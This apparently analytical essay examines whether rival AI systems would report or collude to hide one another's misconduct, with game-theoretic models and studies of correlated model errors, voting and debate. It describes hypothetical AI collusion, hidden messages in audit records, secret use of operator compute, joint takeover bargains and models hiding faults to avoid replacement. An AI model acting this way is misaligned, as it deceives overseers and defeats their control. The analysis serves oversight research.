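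Eric Drexler focuses more on how developers divide up the work than on competing individuals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can readily prevent collusion even among question-answering systems far more capable than people. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes how such systems could handle a large project. Competing models propose and criticise plans, and people choose one with advice from other competing models. Specialised agents then carry it out while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

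In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose institutions for AI agents. They doubt that the usual method of training models on people's ratings, which they compare to a parent correcting a child, can work for billions of agents. They want AI systems to have well-defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury, which make a court work no matter who fills them. For example, a labour department's AI system could check whether a company's hiring algorithm discriminates, and companies' systems could check the government's. People would also hold roles in these institutions.

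Their essay does not test such an institution, but it cites their earlier finding that reasoning models solve hard problems better when they simulate a debate between several perspectives. That is some evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but the simulated speakers had no misconduct to hide.

### Whether the systems would have different aims

Giving two AI systems opposing roles does not guarantee that their aims will conflict. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case both earn more if it drags on, although both clients would prefer a quick settlement. Two AI systems acting as prosecutor and defender could likewise share an interest that is not part of either role, especially if they are instances of the same model.

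In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a diversity of types, designs and minds. Buying models from different companies may not provide it, since their training overlaps. For example, if post-training gave several companies' models a strong preference for avoiding replacement, they would have a common reason to hide faults that might get a model replaced, even if they made quite different mistakes in their ordinary work.

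A developer could instead train models on different data or for opposed goals. This costs more than running another copy of the best available model, and some of the models will probably be weaker. The developer would also need to know what aims its training has produced, and rivalry was supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

### What the impossibility proof establishes

In *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) claim on mathematical grounds that nobody can fully align a sufficiently general AI system with human values. They therefore recommend a population of competing, partly aligned agents, so that people can side with whichever are closest to human values.

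Their proof relies on two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an agent whose answers keep changing until a program it runs in the background stops. A procedure that could always tell whether an agent's answers will settle could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

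This reasoning is sound, but it concerns a single procedure that must work for all possible agents. Engineers can still prove things about a particular agent, or build only agents simple enough to verify. They can also control a system without predicting what it will do. A timer that cuts a computer's power after ten seconds will stop any program it is running, without anyone having to solve the halting problem. A bank can cap an agent's spending without knowing what the agent will try to buy. Finding a limit that prevents all serious harm and still lets an agent do useful work is much harder, but neither theorem shows that this is impossible.

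The theorems also give no reason to prefer competition over other methods. A population of agents is itself a computation, so the same reasoning rules out a general procedure for deciding whether its members will keep one another in balance. Some agents may still converge even if no procedure can always tell whether they will. The theorems therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that AI systems cannot fully align with one another either, which would ensure that people can always find AI allies against a harmful system.

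A separate argument in the paper is that if agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 65%, compared with 10% for a single agent. Adding agents therefore helps only if the harmless ones can stop a harmful one. These figures also depend on the agents being independent, and shared causes can make joint harm far more likely, just as they do for joint misses.

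The paper's own experiment casts doubt on that assumption. Several companies' models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Llama, discussed ten contentious questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, while a human participant tried to provoke them. The models expressed agreement 87 more times than disagreement, and the conversations grew more positive in tone. According to ratings by ChatGPT, itself a participant, only the human made a substantial share of risky comments.

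Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to safety restrictions and possibly to shared training data. They also report that the range of themes widened in some conversations, which they see as evidence of useful diversity. The models only talked, so the experiment can't show whether agents with different goals would restrain one another. But it suggests that models from rival companies may have much the same values. Here they mostly agreed on protecting people, which is good for safety but provides little of the competition that the paper recommends.

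### Whether a rival could detect misconduct

Brin argues that only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems that cheat. But speed helps only if the auditing system can see what the other system did. A rival company's auditing system will often see only outputs, because developers treat weights and internal records as trade secrets. It might catch a false invoice, but it would probably miss a plan the other system had not yet carried out.

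Giving the auditor fuller access also creates risks. Records detailed enough to reveal misconduct can also carry messages between the two systems, including ones people would not notice. An auditor that learns to recognise deception also learns a good deal about how to deceive, which makes it more dangerous if its aims are bad.

### A game of reporting and silence

Suppose two systems, A and B, work for the same operator and have been secretly using some of its computing time for their own purposes. Each can report the scheme or stay silent. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

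| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 1, 1 | 6, −5 |
| **A stays silent** | −5, 6 | 4, 4 |

The operator has deliberately put the systems in a prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is the cooperative choice. Each system does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report.

This happens because a system earns more by reporting alone than from its share of the scheme (6 against 4), and because it does better to report if the other system reports (1 against −5). If reporting alone earned only 3, mutual silence would also be stable, and both systems would prefer it to mutual reporting.

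Repeated dealings can make silence stable even with the original payoffs. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two systems will meet in the same situation again. Each stays silent until the other reports, and then reports in every later round. Unbroken silence is worth 4 / (1 − δ) to each system on average. A system that reports now gets 6, and then 1 in each later round. It therefore does at least as well by staying silent when:

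4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. If the systems are at least 40% likely to meet again after each round, silence can last.

More generally, let r be the reward for reporting alone, s each system's payoff when both stay silent and b its payoff when both report. Silence can last when δ is at least (r − s) / (r − b). If the systems are 90% likely to meet again, the operator has to raise the reward for reporting alone from 6 to more than 31 to break the silence. The operator could instead give each system a new partner for each task or erase its memory between tasks. Both measures make it harder for the systems to punish a partner that reports, but also make them less useful for long projects.

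Copies of one model could stay silent even if they interact only once. Suppose A believes B will make the same choice as it does with probability c. If A treats its own choice as evidence of B's, it values silence at 4c − 5(1 − c) and reporting at c + 6(1 − c), so silence is better when c is above about 79%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since A's choice does not cause B's, but a model could reason this way regardless. Two copies given nearly the same information could easily be more than 79% likely to choose alike.

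All these calculations assume that the operator can give a system something it wants. A reward of processing power means little to a system that values only the success of the hidden scheme. Such a system might also accept being shut down if its partner could continue the scheme. An operator that doesn't know its systems' aims can't be sure that the real payoffs match the ones in its table.

### Whether capable systems would make a deal

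Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, expects highly capable systems to cooperate rather than betray one another. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises his view. The best outcome for the systems would be to read one another's code, negotiate over control of the future and adopt a shared utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that reflects the bargain. Each would get at least as much of what it values as it could have won by fighting.

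Such a deal would overcome both of Fearon's main obstacles to peace. Agents that could read each other's code would have trouble lying about their strength, and each could check that the other would keep its promises. The same ability that made AI systems less likely to fight would therefore also help them collude. People would be at a disadvantage in these negotiations, because they cannot yet read a large model well enough to predict it and have no code of their own for an AI system to check.

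Rival AI systems could agree to take over together without sharing any aims. Suppose each values its own full control of the future at 1, and both the other's control and being switched off at 0. Taking over together and tossing a coin for control would then be worth 0.5 to each. People would have to offer a system more than 0.5 to make exposing its partner worthwhile. The incentive to cooperate would disappear only if their aims were nearly opposite. If each valued the other's control at −1, for example, the coin toss would be worth 0, no better than being switched off.

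*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also disputes that people could play such systems off against each other. People might be like a small country trying to exploit the rivalry between two empires. The empires may want different things but still understand each other much better than the country understands either, so they could agree to divide the country between them.

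This objection is strongest for systems that could take over. If a joint takeover has only a 10% chance of succeeding, and the systems would be switched off if it failed, the coin toss is worth 0.05, so a much smaller reward is enough to persuade a system to expose the plan. Reading code also reveals less about a language model than about an ordinary program, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that researchers can only partly interpret. Models might learn to predict one another in other ways, but *Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes an ideal bargain between future systems and is not evidence that current systems can make one.

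People could also be part of the winning coalition. If one of several systems partly shares human aims, it may prefer an alliance with people to one with the other systems, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues hope. For that to happen, its aims must be closer to those of people than to those of the other systems, and people must control something it needs, such as electricity or hardware. Rivalry would then protect people only if individual systems were at least partly aligned.

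### Drexler's conditions and what they cost

Drexler denies that his argument against inevitable collusion assumes any limit on intelligence. His opponents claim that highly capable systems will always collude, so he needs to show only that some arrangements prevent it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it. Drexler considers most of the hindering conditions practical and often attractive for other reasons, but all of them have likely drawbacks, which are listed in the last column of the table.

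| What helps collusion | What hinders it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | More computing, and more false alarms to investigate |
| A scheme that survives if some systems refuse to join | A scheme that fails unless every system joins | One mistaken or malicious system can block good work |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Extra training, and probably some weaker models |
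| Free communication | A few controlled channels | Systems cannot pool evidence of a fault |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can barely see | Systems learn less from earlier work |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Separate information for each system | An auditor may lack the context to recognise misconduct |

These conditions can reinforce one another. Suppose 20 systems know about a scheme, a single report would end it, and each system has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the scheme has a 36% chance of surviving. With 50 systems, the chance falls to 8%. But if all the systems are copies that make the same choice, the chance is 95% however many there are.

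Separate information is probably the most useful of these conditions in the reporting game, because a system that can't tell whether its partner reported can't punish it for reporting. But separating information also makes wrongdoing harder to detect, since an auditor that sees only one payment may miss a fraud that the full set would reveal.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to develop in nearly the opposite direction. They describe agents that persist on a computer, meet others on a social network, copy themselves to work on parts of a task and then combine the results. Such agents have similar histories, deal with each other repeatedly and have many chances to communicate. Drexler lists all three as conditions that help collusion. Even if he is right that people can prevent collusion, companies may prefer agents that remember and talk freely because those agents get more done.

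### Whether people could act on a report

A report of misconduct is useful only if someone can check it and stop the misconduct. Drexler would have people choose among plans, while Evans and colleagues would give people roles within the institutions. Brin suggests that customers could punish bad systems quickly by refusing to deal with them, but declines to say how a court for AI systems would judge an accusation. Without a reliable court, two systems could accuse each other, and people would have to decide which to believe. Another AI system could advise them, but they would then have to decide whether to trust it.

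Larger rewards make this problem worse. The reward of 31 that would break a lasting silence also gives systems a reason to invent accusations. Suppose people accept a fraction f of false reports and fine a system an amount k for each report they reject. A false report pays when:

31f > k(1 − f)

If people accept 5% of false reports, a fine of 2 is enough to deter false reports. If they accept half, the fine has to be at least 31. But the fine also falls on honest systems whose reports people wrongly reject. If people also accept only half of true reports, a true report is worth 0.5 × 31 − 0.5 × 31 = 0 on average, while silence about the computing scheme is worth 4. No mixture of rewards and fines can help people who accept true and false reports equally often, because both kinds of report then have the same average value.

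Drexler's use of competing critics could help people judge more accurately, since one system may point out evidence that another left out. This is most promising when evidence is much easier to check than to find. An AI system might take hours to find a test that exposes a faulty program, but a person can rerun that test in seconds. People cannot check an accusation about another system's intentions this way.

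### Harm to people outside the contest

Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors in groups of AI agents, including unequal information and problems of commitment and trust. They treat miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate failures. A measure that reduces collusion can therefore increase conflict. For example, if an operator rewards a system for weakening its rivals, the systems may stop protecting one another and start sabotaging one another.

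Suppose two hospitals use competing scheduling agents, and each agent receives more processing power whenever it exposes a fault in the other. An agent could look for faults by sending the other hospital thousands of fake booking requests. This might expose a real error, but it would also delay patients' appointments. The hospitals could ban fake bookings, but they would then also need to detect violations.

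Group loyalty inherited from humans could make rival AI systems less accurate when they report one another's misconduct. Agents that favour their own group may accuse outsiders too readily and overlook misconduct by copies of themselves. A developer that encouraged hostility between models would get more accusations, but less reliable ones.

The form of the reward matters too. If the two scheduling agents compete for a fixed pool of processing power, each has an incentive to make the other perform worse, even if the other has done nothing wrong. A fixed payment for each confirmed fault would remove that incentive while still rewarding the agents for exposing faults. But it would not stop an agent with something to hide from attacking the system that audits it.

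## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

An AI system auditing a rival cannot report a fault it overlooks, even if it has every reason to expose that rival. Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes, because hundreds of models have already answered the same thousands of questions.

### Wrong answers that models share

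Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the records of two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On Stanford University's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

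When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a buyer who picked them for their different makers would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but agreement this close suggests a common origin.

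In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The table shows how the features of two models affected their agreement. The last row adds up the separate effects that Kim and colleagues report for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

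| Pair of models | Hugging Face, same wrong answer | Helm, same wrong answer | Résumés, correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not known | not known |
| Both well above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, how often two models agreed on their mistakes depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Two accurate models from rival companies therefore tended to do so more often than two average models from one company. On the résumé ratings, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

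More accurate models can share fewer mistakes in total, even if they agree more often when both are wrong, because they make fewer mistakes. If two models each miss 40% of questions independently, and choose the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both miss, they share a wrong answer on 8% of all questions. If each independently misses 10%, and they choose the same wrong answer on three quarters of the questions they both miss, the figure is 0.75%.

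Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, with its own answers as the answer key. Such a judge overrates another model by the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer, minus the share that only the other model answers correctly. Judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own developer, and underrated stronger ones. A developer who used such a judge to check whether a new model had surpassed the judge would tend to miss the improvement.

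The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where each firm hired one person and applicants chose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out of every job.

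### A similarity score and three results

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score that they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their accuracy stayed the same but their answers were otherwise unrelated. If each model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them by chance. They would choose the same wrong option on another 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, the score is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

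Two models that are each right 90% of the time have an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they agree on 82% of questions, they score only 0.04, even though they agree more often than the first pair.

The full version uses the probability a model assigns to each option rather than only its final choice. If one model assigns 60% to option A and 40% to B, and another assigns 70% to A and 30% to B, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

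Goel and colleagues used this score and found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% correct against 41%). Across all the judges, similarity and judged accuracy had an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

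Differences between models also helped in training. In 180 training runs, a small model labelled examples and a larger model learned from the labels. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

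Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the teacher had. The researchers separately trained each large model on the true answers, then took the test questions that this version got wrong and the small teacher got right. The student that had learned from the teacher answered 42% of them correctly. Models that make different mistakes can therefore correct each other in training as well as in review.

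The third result, that more capable models are more similar to each other, is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on AI checkers. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training does not seem to make models more varied. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

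### Forecasts, estimates and law

Both studies mostly cover models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Studies from 2026 cover other subjects and, in some cases, newer models.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the outcomes. Without the questions where this seemed likely, the correlation was 0.78.

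Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise, but the method cannot support this. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Two people who picked a random number between 0% and 100% for each question, without reading it, would have errors that correlate at 0.75 if half the events happened. Spiro's figure for humans, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is not fair. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

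The three models did share a tendency to overestimate how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also reports that this bias varied across five topics in almost the same way as that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. These figures are weak evidence on whether models inherit human misjudgements, because five topics are too few to make either one reliable and the outcomes are again used to calculate both the models' bias and the humans'.

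*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a firmer result, from questions that asked small models to estimate quantities. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, even after accounting for a common trend with the size of the answer. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families, which again suggests that having different developers is a poor indicator of independence.

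Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, and that no vote can recover many of the correct answers that at least one model gives.

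The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the study does not define it exactly or give a chance rate. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance rate is well above one third. That share is always 100% when only one model fails a question, and it averages 67% when two models fail and pick at random among three wrong options.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points above their average accuracy of 74.6%, so it would have helped someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. But if 15 models with that average accuracy had made independent errors, their vote would have been about 98% accurate, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

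The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because if 15 models had guessed every answer at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of the questions.

Manrique and colleagues also report that models cluster by capability rather than by developer, since Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Two models that are both right nearly 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated.

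### How far the questions explain the shared mistakes

Models can make the same mistakes because they resemble one another or because the questions would mislead almost anyone. The earlier score of 0.5 could come entirely from the questions. Suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right. On the hard half, each model independently chooses the right answer 40% of the time and the same tempting wrong option 60% of the time. Each model is then right on 70% of all questions. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the hard ones, so they agree on 76% of all questions, which gives a score of 0.5.

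Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much difficulty matters by reanalysing the two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form gives the probability of a correct response as:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here ability is a property of the model, d measures how easy the question is, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item so that the method could also account for tempting wrong options. The excess agreement then shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

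Finding no shared mistakes beyond what question difficulty explains does not show that models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the questions it affects will always look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, difficulty seemed to explain all the mistakes they shared. As the researchers added models from other companies, the OpenAI models' mistakes began to look alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so every measurement of excess agreement depends on assumptions.

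They therefore reach no conclusion about Helm. They conclude that the more varied Hugging Face models do share some real similarity, because these fell into two groups that matched the models' contributors and families more closely than they matched overall accuracy.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting options in another way. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, questions from ten sets of tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly wrong answers tended to coincide. Pairs still failed together more than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, so tempting options do not explain all of the shared failures. But the expected rate relied on each model's overall error rate, so differences in difficulty between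 questions could still account for some of the excess.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, as a computer compresses a file, because texts that share patterns compress much better together than apart. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found an excess of 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with an excess of 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

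Pairs of models with similar ideas in their answers failed together about as often as pairs with different ideas. A buyer cannot judge whether two models are independent by comparing a few of their answers.

Two models checking the same work can both miss a fault because the models are alike or because the fault is hard to see. The damage is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a less similar model helps when the models are alike, but a fault that is hard for every model to see requires another kind of check, such as running the program or asking a specialist.

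Faults in a test can make models appear to share a mistake. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, the researchers noticed that some answers marked wrong fitted all the clues, so they reviewed every unchecked answer that had occurred at least six times and added the valid ones to the key. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received or a ruling issued after their training. One answer option contradicted itself, giving a figure as "thirty percent (10%)".

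Faulty answer keys could also cause part of the rise in similarity among better models. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and the models give the correct ones, these questions make up about 8% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60% and half of those of a model that scores 94%. Faulty keys are probably not the main cause everywhere, since an audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged only 5.5% of questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by 5.3%.

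Weak models may also make the same mistakes because they guess in similar ways. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models with the answer options in different orders. Apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern in their errors followed the answer letter rather than the content of the question. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it cannot explain why the most accurate models agree.

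The leaderboard studies also did not compare the models with a group of people answering the same questions. People share misconceptions too, and the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same errors without talking to one another. The measurements show that models are far from independent, but they do not show that a panel of models is less independent than a panel of people.

### Whether shared errors predict shared misconduct

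All these studies score answers against an answer key. A check on an agent often has to catch other failures, such as the agent agreeing to carry out a harmful request. Two models that make the same mistake about Colombian tax law may still respond differently to such a request.

Models may differ more in how they behave than in what they know, because they learn facts from much the same public text, but each developer decides in post-training what its model should refuse. In Affonso's games, for example, some models hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and others usually did, although they had probably learned from similar text.

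Post-training could also make models fail alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones, which could pass on weaknesses along with skills. It proposes measuring the risk from attacks across a pool of models instead of one at a time. Safety methods may also overlap. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, works much like training a model to refuse. A developer who used both as separate layers of protection would then have less protection than expected.

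In Kryshtal's conversations about armed conflicts, more than half of the model configurations usually failed under the same kind of pressure. But that does not show whether they failed in the same conversations more often than their failure rates would predict.

Researchers could measure how often two models make the same mistake by giving both the same 1,000 disguised harmful requests and recording every failure. If each model complied with 50 requests and their failures were independent, both would comply with the same request about 2.5 times on average. If 25 of each model's 50 failures were on the same requests, the correlation between their failures would be about 0.47. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison within each type of disguise, since some disguises will fool almost any model.

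Researchers could rank many pairs of models by how often both give the same wrong answers, then check whether this predicts how often both comply with the same harmful requests. Such predictions are weak even between tests of knowledge. Tieman and Markou's compression measure had an average correlation of only −0.22 with shared failure after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They tested models without tools or memory, and suggest studying agents next.

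## Experiments in which models vote, discuss and debate

Models that share many mistakes still disagree on some questions, and developers need a procedure for turning those disagreements into better answers. The simplest is a vote. In a discussion, models read one another's answers and may change their own before they vote. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Many papers also call discussion "multi-agent debate", although the models in a discussion are all trying to find the right answer rather than to win.

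### Choosing models for a vote

When models make independent mistakes, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. On true-or-false questions, randomly switching some of a stronger model's answers would lower its accuracy to that of an independent weaker model, so replacing the stronger model with the weaker one cannot improve the panel.

Majority voting improves accuracy less when models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 85% of the time but always fail on the same questions, their majority vote is also right 85% of the time. Three models that are each right only 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote if they fail independently.

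In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) measured the benefit of variety among real models. They gave 12 models 8,366 true-or-false questions made from 4,183 medical exam questions. One question asked whether material moves along a nerve fibre in both directions, which it does. Three of four models from different developers answered correctly, although the four averaged only 72% accuracy. A panel of GPT models that averaged 81% answered incorrectly because most of its members made the same mistake.

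The researchers compared panels of the most accurate models with panels built one model at a time. The second kind started with the most informative model, then repeatedly added the model whose answers gave the most information about the correct answer that the panel's answers didn't already give. The researchers used 80% of the questions to learn which answer was usually correct for each combination of responses, rather than counting votes, and tested the panels on the rest. They repeated this with 10,000 true-or-false questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects.

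| Questions | Panel size | Errors, most accurate models | Errors, models chosen for added information | Errors, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% | about 17% |
| MMLU | 4 | 15.0% | 14.4% | about 15% |

The more varied panels did better, but only by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. The panels of the most accurate models did no better than their best member alone, though this comparison is rough because the single-model figures come from one run each. This resembles the vote on Colombian law, in which the 15 models together did worse than their best member.

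In one medical run, the varied panel consisted of GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, so a model's developer predicted independence better here than in the leaderboard studies. Variety alone was not enough. A third method, which penalised any similarity between answers, quickly added two models that were only about 66% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

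Adding more models cannot remove the errors they share. For an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally correlated models, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate is:

lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here e is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correlation ρ applies to the models' underlying tendencies to fail, so it is higher than the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.55 (the average in the medical test), even a panel of unlimited size is wrong on about 13% of questions, the ones that more than half of all such models get wrong. With ρ at 0.25, the limit would be about 5%.

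Large panels also made the researchers' method less reliable. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations of true and false, but the researchers had only 8,000 MMLU questions for learning what each combination meant. With all 13 models, the error rate was about 17%, higher than the best single model's.

### Whether discussion improves on a vote

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a widely used form of discussion in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Each model first answers alone and gives its reasoning. It then reads the other models' responses and answers again, and after a few rounds the majority answer becomes the final one. On six tasks that tested reasoning and factual knowledge, this method did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work.

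A school mathematics problem shows how discussion could produce a better answer than a vote. One party venue charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food, while another charges $25 per guest with food included. The task is to find the number of guests at which the two cost the same, which is 10. Suppose two of three models leave out the $5 food charge and answer 8. A vote gives 8, but in a discussion those two models can read the third model's working, correct their mistake and switch to 10. The third model might instead switch to 8 to match the majority.

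Voting on several answers can improve on a single answer even without discussion, so the important comparison is between the result of a discussion and a vote taken before the models talk. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy for two models, each using the form of discussion that worked best for it.

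| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.5% |

With Qwen, voting beat discussion only because of the arithmetic questions. Voting got 99% of those right, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion. On the other six question sets, discussion averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2 percentage points when arithmetic was excluded. Discussion did not always reduce accuracy, but it seldom improved it enough to justify the extra computation.

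Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why discussion might not help. In their model, an agent's belief resembles an urn of balls. Suppose an agent has 3 balls for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer given, including its own. If five such agents answer, an average round adds 3 right balls and 2 wrong ones, and the expected share of right balls stays the same:

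(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

In any one discussion, the share may rise or fall by chance, but its average doesn't change. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

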